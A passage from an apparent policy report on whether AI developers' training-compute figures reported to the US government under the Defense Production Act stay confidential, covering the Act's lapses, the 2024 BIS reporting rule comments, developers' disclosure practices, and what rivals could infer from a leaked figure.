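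- **A claim that the government took its property.** In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing trade secrets can require compensation if the government had promised to keep them secret. The national defense exception weakens this claim, because the firm knew about it in advance. On the other hand, Monsanto chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell pesticides, while a DPA survey is compulsory.
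- **A lawsuit against the rival.** Trade secret law can reach a competitor that knowingly uses leaked information. It is unlikely to help if the figure first appeared in a newspaper, since by then it is no longer secret.

All of these would take years, and the firm would have to prove its loss. That is especially hard with a leaked compute figure, because the harm comes from decisions that a rival might have made without the leak. A developer estimating what a leak would cost should probably assume that it will recover nothing.

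### A promise with an expiry date

Most of the DPA, including section 705, expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The law that ended the second lapse extended the Act only to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defense authorization act then extended it to 30 September 2026 (updated version, 2026).

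The next extension lasted only ten weeks. A government funding bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. The bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law on 2 September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). In early December 2026, section 705 was therefore days from expiring unless Congress acted again.

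It isn't clear how an expiry would affect reports BIS already holds. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised in *Defense Production Act Lapse* that agencies couldn't award new contracts with priority over a supplier's other customers, but could arguably place orders under existing ones. The firm relied on a provision that preserves contracts and other obligations. A promise of confidentiality might count as an obligation, but the provision was evidently written with money and supplies in mind.

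The power to demand information under section 705 lasts while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", yet section 705 is among the provisions that expire. The sensible way to reconcile the two is to read the whole section, including the confidentiality clause, as remaining in force for two more years, since it would be strange if the government could still demand secrets but no longer had to keep them. BIS may soon need this reading. Newsroom America, which reposts government releases, carried a November 2026 announcement that the War Department and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on 3D printing. If that survey relies on section 705, some answers will probably arrive after 11 December.

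Section 706(b) (50 U.S.C. § 4556(b)) preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over rights, liabilities and offenses that arose before the expiry date. An official who leaked a report on 10 December could still face trial in January. If the leak happened on 12 December, prosecutors would have to argue that the prohibition had survived the expiry, perhaps through the two-year period. The firm could argue that it gained a right to confidentiality when it submitted the report, though no court appears to have settled this.

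Commerce has won similar disputes over the Export Administration Act, which also had a confidentiality clause and also lapsed repeatedly. In *Times Publishing v. Department of Commerce* (2001) and *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), appeals courts let the department keep export licensing records secret despite the lapses. Those decisions relied on Congress's evident wish to continue the protection, and a court could infer the same wish from the DPA's 53 renewals. Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would also remain in force, because neither has an expiry date.

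The practical risk from a lapse is therefore modest, and it is smaller for compute figures than for most of what BIS asked about. A notice that a training run will start within six months loses most of its value to a rival once the model is released, while a description of how a developer protects its weights could stay dangerous for much longer.

### What the DPA Modernization Act would change

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 for firms that refuse to answer and for officials who leak. For officials, the increase would mostly match what the general sentencing law already allows.

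The bill would also narrow the government's power to demand information. The president can now demand whatever is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer or enforce the Act. The bill would delete "or appropriate, in his discretion" and restrict industry studies to essential information. A developer could then argue more convincingly that BIS doesn't need, say, its full training schedule. The bill's ban on collecting sensitive personal information would do little for developers, since it protects individuals rather than companies.

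The bill would require anyone challenging an action under the Act to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. That might produce a quicker and more consistent answer about the national defense exception, but the firm would lose the chance to develop its evidence before a trial judge. The bill would not change the exception or add a right to advance notice, damages or limits on how agencies use the reports, so it would give a firm that mainly fears regulation little new reason to report.

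The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August. In June, Representative Palmer of Alabama proposed a simpler alternative, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would have extended the existing Act to September 2031 without changing section 705(d).

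## What industry told the government about the 2024 reporting rule

BIS asked for public comments on its proposed reporting rule by 11 October 2024. Three large trade associations objected first that the reports would take too much work, and then asked BIS to protect the information better. Taken at face value, their letters suggest that firms cared more about paperwork than secrecy, contrary to the invented figures in the earlier example, but the associations had several reasons to put paperwork first in a public letter to a regulator, whatever their members feared most.

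### The dispute over 333 hours

BIS estimated in the Federal Register that reporting would take up to 15 companies a combined 5,000 hours a year, but did not explain how it reached this figure. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, CCIA calculated that this came to 333 hours per company and wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), made the same calculation and said its members' experience suggested considerably more. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and also concluded that the estimate was too low.

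They were probably right that the estimate of 333 hours a year was too low. It allows about 83 hours a quarter, or two weeks' work for one person, to answer BIS's whole questionnaire. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce expected firms to need help from lawyers, the teams that run computing infrastructure, build models and test them, and the business staff who forecast customers' demand for compute. If ten people each spent two weeks on every quarterly report, the total would be 3,200 hours a year, almost ten times the estimate. Some firms also knew what the work involved because they had already answered the January 2024 survey.

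None of the three associations offered its own figure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce described 333 hours as the most BIS expected each firm to spend, but it is the least. Dividing BIS's total by five companies instead of 15 gives 1,000 hours each, so BIS may have expected more work per firm than the associations assumed.

Even if the estimate of hours were ten times too low, the reports wouldn't be expensive for these companies. At $300 an hour, 3,200 hours cost about $1 million. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of their maximum speed. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, agreed with BIS in *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that compliance would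 cost little compared with developing large models. Staff time may be a bigger constraint than money, since the people best able to answer BIS's questions are often the ones building the models.

The deadlines could also have burdened firms. They would have had 30 days to submit their original answers, and CCIA asked for 60. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the firm would have had 14 days to resubmit it, and another 14 if the new version was also incomplete. All three associations asked whether firms would have to keep describing a cluster or model they had already reported. BIS was inconsistent on this point. In its introduction to the rule, it promised a simple notification for firms with nothing new to report, but the draft regulation allowed one only for firms with no reportable activities at all.

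### Why less frequent reports would help with more than paperwork

CCIA and SIIA asked that companies report once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked that they report only once a year. All three cited the burden of reporting, but an annual schedule would also have changed what the government learned and when.

If firms had to send BIS their six-month plans only once a year, on 15 April, a developer that decided in May to train a model from November to January would first report the run the following April, perhaps after releasing the model. This delay would suit firms that worried about the government intervening in their training runs, but also firms that worried about leaks, because old plans are less useful to a rival. The request for annual reports is therefore weak evidence that firms disliked the paperwork itself.

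Twice-yearly reports would halve the paperwork without leaving such a gap, as long as firms kept to their plans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, considered anything less frequent insufficient. It also wanted firms to report unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week, partly to remove any incentive to start risky runs just after filing a report.

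### Requests for more secrecy

BIS had already said that it would treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act. CCIA acknowledged this but still wanted the rule to state that the reports were exempt from disclosure under FOIA, and to describe how BIS would keep them secure. It also asked for "data minimization", meaning that BIS would collect no more than it needed. CCIA argued that these measures would protect proprietary information and build trust between BIS and companies.

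SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether FOIA would apply, and to store the reports in an isolated system that made them difficult to copy out. It also wanted strict limits on the data collected, with each request narrowly tailored to national defense. In two sentences near the end of its letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked BIS to keep the reports confidential, secure and exempt from FOIA. BIS had already offered part of this in its explanation of the rule, but the draft regulation itself had no confidentiality clause.

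BIS could easily have made a statement about FOIA. It couldn't create a new exemption, because only Congress can do that, but it could have committed to the position that existing exemptions covered the reports.

The request doesn't show whom the firms feared, because FOIA is open to competitors and also to journalists and campaign groups, whose findings might lead to new regulation. Data minimization is even more ambiguous, because a shorter questionnaire reduces the work of reporting and the information the government can act on, as well as what could leak. None of the three letters mentions a competitor obtaining a report. CCIA came closest by referring to proprietary information, while SIIA wrote about malicious actors and cited recent breaches of government-held information.

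SIIA also commented on individual survey questions, which suggests that some of its members had seen the January 2024 survey. It asked BIS to let firms explain how their safety policies were changing, because which safeguards to use was often more relevant than whether to "pause" development. It also warned that outside evaluators usually can't say whether a model is suitable for release. These comments are about how the government would interpret firms' answers. A firm that reported no plans to pause, for instance, might reasonably worry that officials would use its answer to argue for a rule requiring it to pause.

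### The argument over email

Under the proposal, firms would have sent their quarterly notifications to an ordinary government email address. BIS could have chosen another method for the detailed answers, so the emails might have contained only a list of planned training runs and clusters, though that list would still have covered six months of a developer's plans.

CCIA asked for a safer way to submit reports than email. SIIA explained that people often encrypt an attachment and then send the password in a separate email, so anyone who breaks into the mailbox gets both. SIIA suggested a secure portal like the one the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses to collect statements from software suppliers.

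Supporters of the rule had similar complaints. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) for end-to-end encryption, so that only authorised BIS staff could read the notifications. BIS could have done this by publishing an encryption key alongside its email address. METR also wanted strict access controls, defences against phishing, and guidelines on how BIS would share the information inside and outside the agency. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform.

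These groups had no large training runs to protect. Their agreement suggests that email was a poor choice, and it makes the associations' complaint weaker evidence of what firms feared, because anyone who wanted the rule to work had a reason to ask for a better system.

Commenters disagreed, however, about how much BIS should collect and who should see it. MIRI accepted that the information was extremely sensitive but argued that this shouldn't excuse insufficient reporting. It proposed several tiers of secrecy, with the most protection for algorithmic secrets and cybersecurity details. Test results could go to selected agencies, and low-risk information would need fewer controls. MIRI also wanted BIS to ask about new training techniques, internal forecasts and employees who had recently left.

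The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) asked BIS to add requirements for raw red-team data, a registry of large collections of AI chips, and notice within a week of any unforeseen model behaviour. The think tank IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that BIS share critical safety and security information with other organisations, perhaps by acting as a clearing house.

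A developer reading these letters could reasonably conclude that BIS might add questions to its questionnaire. A description of a new training technique would be far more useful to a rival than a notice that a run will exceed 10^26 operations, so some of the associations' concern about secrecy may have been about what BIS would ask later.

### The companies that are missing

Searches found no letters from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, IBM, Nvidia, the cloud provider CoreWeave or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. Some of them may still have filed letters, which might appear only on the government's comment website. BIS also let commenters submit confidential versions if they justified the secrecy and supplied a public version, so a developer's most specific worries about its rivals could be in pages that only BIS can read.

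Cloud providers' views on the rule are almost as hard to find. BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and IBM, wrote to the Commerce Department in April 2024, but its comments addressed a different proposal, about cloud services and malicious foreign users (BSA, 2024).

The only letter found from an individual company is Mozilla's (2024). Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and doesn't train models anywhere near the threshold. It didn't object to the rule on confidentiality grounds, and even wanted BIS to ask about training data and red-team tests for bias. Its main concern was open-source projects, where a volunteer may not know who started the project or what the others plan to do. It also asked when an idea becomes a "planned" activity, since a start-up might discuss a training run long before it could pay for one. Mozilla was more direct than the associations about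 regulatory consequences. It repeated an earlier warning against export controls on open-source AI, which it called a blunt instrument, although the proposed rule contained no such controls.

### Did anyone object to reporting compute?

None of the letters objects to telling the government how much compute a training run used. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, came closest to objecting in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*. It opposed using compute to decide who must report, because a model trained with less compute can be more dangerous than one trained with more, and preferred thresholds based on performance. A firm worried about secrecy might not welcome that change, since the government would then need to know how capable the model was.

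| Commenter | Burden and scope | Secrecy and handling | Reporting compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Reports once or twice a year, 60 days to answer | FOIA exemption, less data, safer than email | No objection, wants consistent measurement |
| SIIA | Reports once or twice a year, narrower survey | Clarity on FOIA, less data, safer than email | No objection, wants consistent measurement |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Annual reports only | FOIA exemption, secure storage | No objection |
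| Mozilla | Clearer duties for open-source projects | No complaint | No objection, wants regular threshold updates |
| Center for Data Innovation | Too heavy for open-source projects | No complaint | Opposes compute as the trigger |
| Center for AI Policy | Costs are minimal | Encrypted file sharing | Supports compute threshold for now |
| METR | Scope is suitably limited | Encryption, rules on sharing | No objection |
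| MIRI | Wants more reporting | Tiers of secrecy | No objection, wants more detail on clusters |
| IAPS | Wants extra reports between quarters | Wants more sharing | No objection |
| Future of Life Institute | Wants more reporting | Confidential channel for employees | No objection, wants a chip registry |

CCIA and SIIA both asked BIS to adopt the Frontier Model Forum's principles for calculating training compute. The method matters because it can determine who has to report. For example, a chip often multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step, which BIS proposed counting as two operations. A training run that totals 1.6 × 10^26 operations by that method would total about 0.8 × 10^26, below the threshold, if each step counted as one. The associations may have wanted consistency for this reason, but a firm determined to keep its compute secret would be unlikely to ask for better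 instructions on how to report it.

BIS hadn't listed the exact amount of compute among its topics, so the commenters' silence about whether that figure is sensitive is weaker evidence that they didn't mind reporting it. Still, CCIA wrote about "measuring and reporting compute", so it evidently expected firms to provide a number. This fits the idea that developers mind reporting their compute much less than answering the rest of the questionnaire.

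### Why firms might complain about paperwork first

BIS had asked for comments on the reporting schedule, then on how to collect and store the information, then on the thresholds. CCIA and SIIA addressed those topics in the same order, so where confidentiality appears in their letters shows very little about how much it mattered to them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce followed the list less closely and still gave confidentiality much less space than the burden of reporting. Its letter is the best evidence of the three that industry was more concerned about paperwork than about confidentiality.

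Burden is also an easy complaint to make. BIS had published an estimate of it, which an association could dispute without admitting anything awkward. But a firm that says it fears what the regulator will do with its answers gives the regulator a reason to examine them more closely. The letters therefore probably understate the fear of regulation even more than the fear of leaks.

An association also has to write something its members can agree on. SIIA had nearly 400 members, including academic publishers and education companies. If BIS was right about how many companies would have to report, at least 96 percent of SIIA's members had nothing to report. Those that did may have been competitors, and an association can't easily argue that one member might misuse another's secrets. It can more easily complain about paperwork, because all its members can support that.

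The biggest difficulty is that everyone commented on a rule that already promised confidentiality. In the earlier example, the expected cost of a leak was $2 million without the promise and $500,000 with it. If the paperwork cost $1 million rather than $100,000, a firm would rank paperwork above leaks when commenting on the rule with the promise, but would rank leaks first without it. BIS never proposed a version without the promise, so there are no letters about one to compare.

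## What AI firms publish and withhold about their scale

What developers publish may be better evidence of what they want to keep secret than what trade associations tell regulators, because the associations are trying to persuade. A few years ago, developers often published their training compute. In an appendix, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, lists 3.14 × 10^23 operations for the largest model. Google's 2022 PaLM paper gives about 2.5 × 10^24.

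### How the figures disappeared

With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped disclosing its models' scale. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The next day Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being. In its PaLM 2 report two months later, Google said only that the largest version was smaller than the largest PaLM and used more compute.

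The GPT-4 report contains a chart of training compute, but OpenAI rescaled the axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. The chart shows that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller training runs, which required measuring the compute of each run.

Other developers became less open too. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers started asking companies for information directly in 2024, then changed many of the questions and added new companies in 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Training compute was among the subjects companies were most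 opaque about that year.

The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, largely through its own estimates. Meta was an exception because it published a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Outsiders have had even less information since then. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It could only speculate that Mythos used about 10^27 operations, ten times the American threshold of 2023.

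Paperwork can't explain this silence, because OpenAI already had the figure for GPT-4 and could have published it by labelling an axis. No law yet attached duties to a model's training compute either, as President Biden's executive order was still seven months away. Even in September 2024, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues wrote in *AI Model Registries* that governments had to rely on what developers volunteered. That was slightly exaggerated, since BIS had sent its mandatory survey in January, but it was accurate for most of the period. A firm could still dislike the 2024 rule for its paperwork, because answering a long questionnaire every quarter is much more work than publishing one number.

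### Why else a firm might keep quiet

Copyright is an alternative explanation for firms' secrecy. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over the text they used for training, which gives firms good reason to say little about their data. They have less reason to hide their compute, because someone who knew a model's compute and size could roughly estimate how much text the developer had used, but not which books.

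Embarrassment about cost or energy use doesn't explain the secrecy well either, because the same companies advertise their scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres. When xAI launched Grok 3 the following month, it boasted of using ten times the compute of previous leading models, but didn't say how many operations that was.

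A low training compute figure might, however, embarrass a firm. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had published a figure showing this, investors could have taken it as a sign that progress was slowing, even though OpenAI was getting more out of each operation. Public relations therefore remains a plausible reason for not disclosing the compute used for particular models.

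Security explains less of firms' secrecy about compute than competition does, because a compute figure doesn't help anyone break into a developer's computers, though details of its hardware might. OpenAI's appeal to safety seems to rest on the worry that publishing its methods would help other developers build dangerous models sooner. That harm, like the loss of a commercial secret, comes from a rival learning something, so a confidentiality guarantee that keeps the figure from rivals would address both the safety and the commercial worry.

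Fear of future regulation is harder to rule out. Governments were already discussing AI laws in early 2023, and a developer could have guessed that a published figure might later count against it. But Meta published its figure for Llama 3.1 nine days before the EU's AI Act entered into force. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and Llama 3.1 used almost four times that many. Meta evidently saw little value in keeping its compute secret.

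Meta also had less to hide than OpenAI, because it let anyone download Llama 3.1's weights and published the model's size and the amount of training data, from which outsiders could have calculated the compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which also releases its weights, reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours, a figure low enough to be good advertising. Companies that publish no figure generally sell access to closed models, so they have more to lose by helping a competitor. This pattern, together with Sutskever's explanation, makes competition the most likely main reason that companies began withholding compute figures in 2023.

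### What the loss charts of 2026 reveal

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures for pretraining loss or perplexity, which they had previously kept mostly to themselves. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, and perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale. With a fixed method, loss falls predictably as compute rises, so loss figures give some information about scale.

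OpenAI was the first to publish, on 22 November. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the release "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The chart also includes an internal model. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called this "rare transparency".

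The chart plots loss against dates rather than compute. To estimate a model's training compute, a rival would have to guess how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better methods or data. Suppose ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.05 if nothing else changes. A fall of 0.1 could then come from a hundred times more compute with the old methods, or from ten times more compute with methods ten times as efficient.

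Outsiders can still learn something about OpenAI's strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of its progress in between must have come from elsewhere, chiefly reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Mowshowitz also warns that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between the two releases, which may have distorted the scores. OpenAI admits that its test sample was small.

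Anthropic followed on 4 December, when its chief science officer published the company's own curve of loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wrote that labs rarely share such data and stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The charts therefore leave out a stage that the 2024 rule would have counted towards its compute threshold. The two companies' scores aren't directly comparable, because a score depends on the test text and on how the model splits it up. Comparing how fast each company's loss is falling is safer.

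Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, along with measures of how much research AI does and how well people oversee it. But a rival can't work out how much compute a company has just from how it divides it. A developer that devotes a third of its compute to one training run could be using 10^25 operations or 10^27.

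These releases show that a developer will sometimes disclose a secret despite the competitive disadvantage. They also look a little like the unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, in which one firm's disclosure makes another's silence look worse. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its figures four days before it did, and Kaplan described the release as a response in kind. But both companies had recently called for AI development to slow down, so they may simply have wanted the same policy.

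OpenAI also had good news to share with investors and customers. It published the record after its models' loss had begun to fall quickly, and published none during the nearly flat years before. Verrecchia's model would predict this for a firm that finds disclosure costly. But fast progress might also alarm regulators, and Pachocki proposed using loss to set common limits on development. A company that mainly feared regulation would probably not have volunteered the record, although his proposed limits would have been voluntary and OpenAI would have helped design them.

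### Letting evaluators in

Developers have also begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices, where the evaluators can see much more than the public does. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might share what they learned with rivals.

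One of the two people described some of the safeguards under discussion in October. Company employees might watch the evaluators work, and an evaluator placed at one lab might not be allowed to work at another at the same time. The second safeguard is the clearest sign so far that developers fear leaks to rivals specifically, although anonymous accounts of unfinished negotiations are imperfect evidence. A company that feared only regulation or bad publicity would want to control what evaluators published, but would have little reason to care whether they also worked for a competitor.

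The same fear limited what METR could publish about Anthropic. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that the internal data they reviewed included training compute. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. It removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

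METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Readers therefore learned something about the trend in Anthropic's compute without learning how much it used. A government could publish similar conclusions from confidential reports, though readers would have to trust its judgement, as they must trust METR's here.

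### Is commercial secrecy a pretext?

Some critics think companies claim trade secrecy too readily. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that such claims can hide self-serving behaviour, and that regulators and courts shouldn't accept them without scrutiny. They write about systems that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants and job candidates. A company might say it must protect its algorithm from competitors when it really wants to hide the algorithm's errors or bias.

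Cofone and Strandburg object to treating disclosure as all or nothing, since a competitor, a member of the public and a regulator would use the same information differently. They don't deny that some secrets deserve protection, and they propose starting with information that is safe to disclose, such as how often a system makes mistakes and for which groups. If that information looks suspicious, the company should have to justify its choices, and a regulator could demand more. This test doesn't apply directly to training compute, which has no equivalent of an error rate, but one can still ask whether a developer's secrecy fits the competitive harm it fears.

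Commercial secrecy sometimes doesn't explain a firm's silence very well. If GPT-4's compute was a commercial secret in 2023, it should have lost most of its value once competitors had built better models, yet OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the figure since. OpenAI may have worried that old figures would help rivals work out a trend, or that publishing one would lead people to ask for the next. It may also simply have had no reason to publish it. Long silence about an old model is therefore weak evidence of either concern.

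In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read, where it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

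A rival would have gained little from learning that Anthropic was unsure whether the figure was above or below two, but a regulator might have found that important. The difference may only reflect a clumsy summary, and Anthropic did show METR the fuller version and let it publish the disagreement. Still, the episode shows how information with little competitive value can stay private along with real secrets. One of Reuters' sources said that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

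The critics' argument is weaker for training compute than for most of what developers withhold, because a compute figure by itself doesn't reveal misconduct. A regulator would mainly use it to show that a threshold applies. Before there were any thresholds, developers had little reason to hide compute figures from regulators. Since then, they have had more reason to use competition as an excuse, so it is harder to tell why a developer withholds its figures.

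### Silence and concealment

A firm that refuses to publish its training compute may still be willing to share it with a regulator. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details in 2023, it said it planned to share more of them with outside parties who could advise it on the trade-off between secrecy and openness. Anthropic showed METR internal data that it wouldn't publish. Both cases fit the idea that a firm will tell a trusted recipient what it keeps from its rivals, although in both the company could choose the recipient.

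On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full METR report. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

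Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), which has the same title, and asked for the report again, this time on a confidential basis and by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish information doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that will keep it private. If Anthropic worries only about rivals seeing the report, a credible promise of secrecy should make it more willing to share it.

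Anthropic's answer will be only modest evidence, whether it agrees or refuses. A parliamentary committee can't offer the criminal penalties for leaks that the Defense Production Act does, and several politicians would presumably read the report. Anthropic might refuse because it doubts the promise of confidentiality, or because it fears what Parliament would do with the contents. It might agree just because refusing a second time would look bad.

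When a firm openly refuses a request, the committee knows what information it is missing, so the refusal isn't concealment. There seems to be no well-documented case of a developer hiding a reportable training run from a regulator, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successfully hidden run would leave no public record. Governments have also imposed few duties to report training compute, so developers have had few opportunities to break one.

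## What a competitor could learn from a reported compute figure

How much a leak would hurt a developer depends on what its rivals would do differently with the information. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a compute figure could show commercial competitors and rival states how much they would have to invest to replicate a model. They also point out that only a few of a lab's employees may know some of what regulators ask for, so reporting it to the government increases the number of people who could leak it.

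### From compute to model size

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the computer uses each of the model's weights in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group fills gaps in its database of models, gives the resulting rule of thumb:

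training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A rival that learns a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train can infer that the number of weights times the number of training tokens is about 5 × 10^25, but can't tell whether it was a large model trained on a modest amount of text or a small model trained on a lot. To estimate the two numbers separately, the rival has to guess the ratio of tokens to weights. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that about 20 tokens per weight made the best use of a given amount of compute. Developers often use more, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training. Meta used about 38 for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

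Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights (N) and training tokens (D):

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The table applies both formulas to the leaked figure.

| Tokens per weight | Weights | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion | 1.787 |
| 100 | 0.7 trillion | 71 trillion | 1.782 |
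| 500 | 0.3 trillion | 158 trillion | 1.783 |

The largest of these models has five times as many weights as the smallest, yet their predicted losses are almost the same. With a tenth of the compute, the predicted loss would be about 0.04 higher. A compute figure is therefore a better guide to how well a model predicts text than to its size. The exact losses mean little, since Hoffmann and colleagues studied models trained with hundreds of times less compute, and the constants depend on the training text. A serious competitor would use scaling laws fitted to its own models.

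The range of possible sizes is wider for a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, as many now do, because the formula counts only the weights in use. If the model in the example used a tenth of its weights at a time, it would have between 3 trillion and 16 trillion in total. A rival can narrow the range once the model is on sale, because larger models generally run more slowly and cost more. The model's speed and price would also be a better guide than the compute figure to how far the developer could cut prices.

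### What replication would cost

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with another simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50 percent for large runs, and Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. On Nvidia's H100 chips, which peak at about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the run of 3 × 10^26 operations would cost between $250 million and $840 million, or about $420 million at 40 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Using 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast, could roughly halve these costs.

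But the final run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released. If those shares applied to the $420 million run, all the compute used to develop the model would have cost between $1.9 billion and $4.4 billion.

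A follower could avoid some of that expense by learning what worked for the leader, but the compute figure doesn't show which experiments succeeded. Sastry and colleagues are right that the figure gives a rival a price, but that price covers only the final training run.

A leading developer would learn little from that price, since it pays similar bills itself. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, $420 million is about four days' spending. A newcomer would learn more, as would an investor deciding whether to back one or a government planning a national AI programme.

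### What the total leaves out

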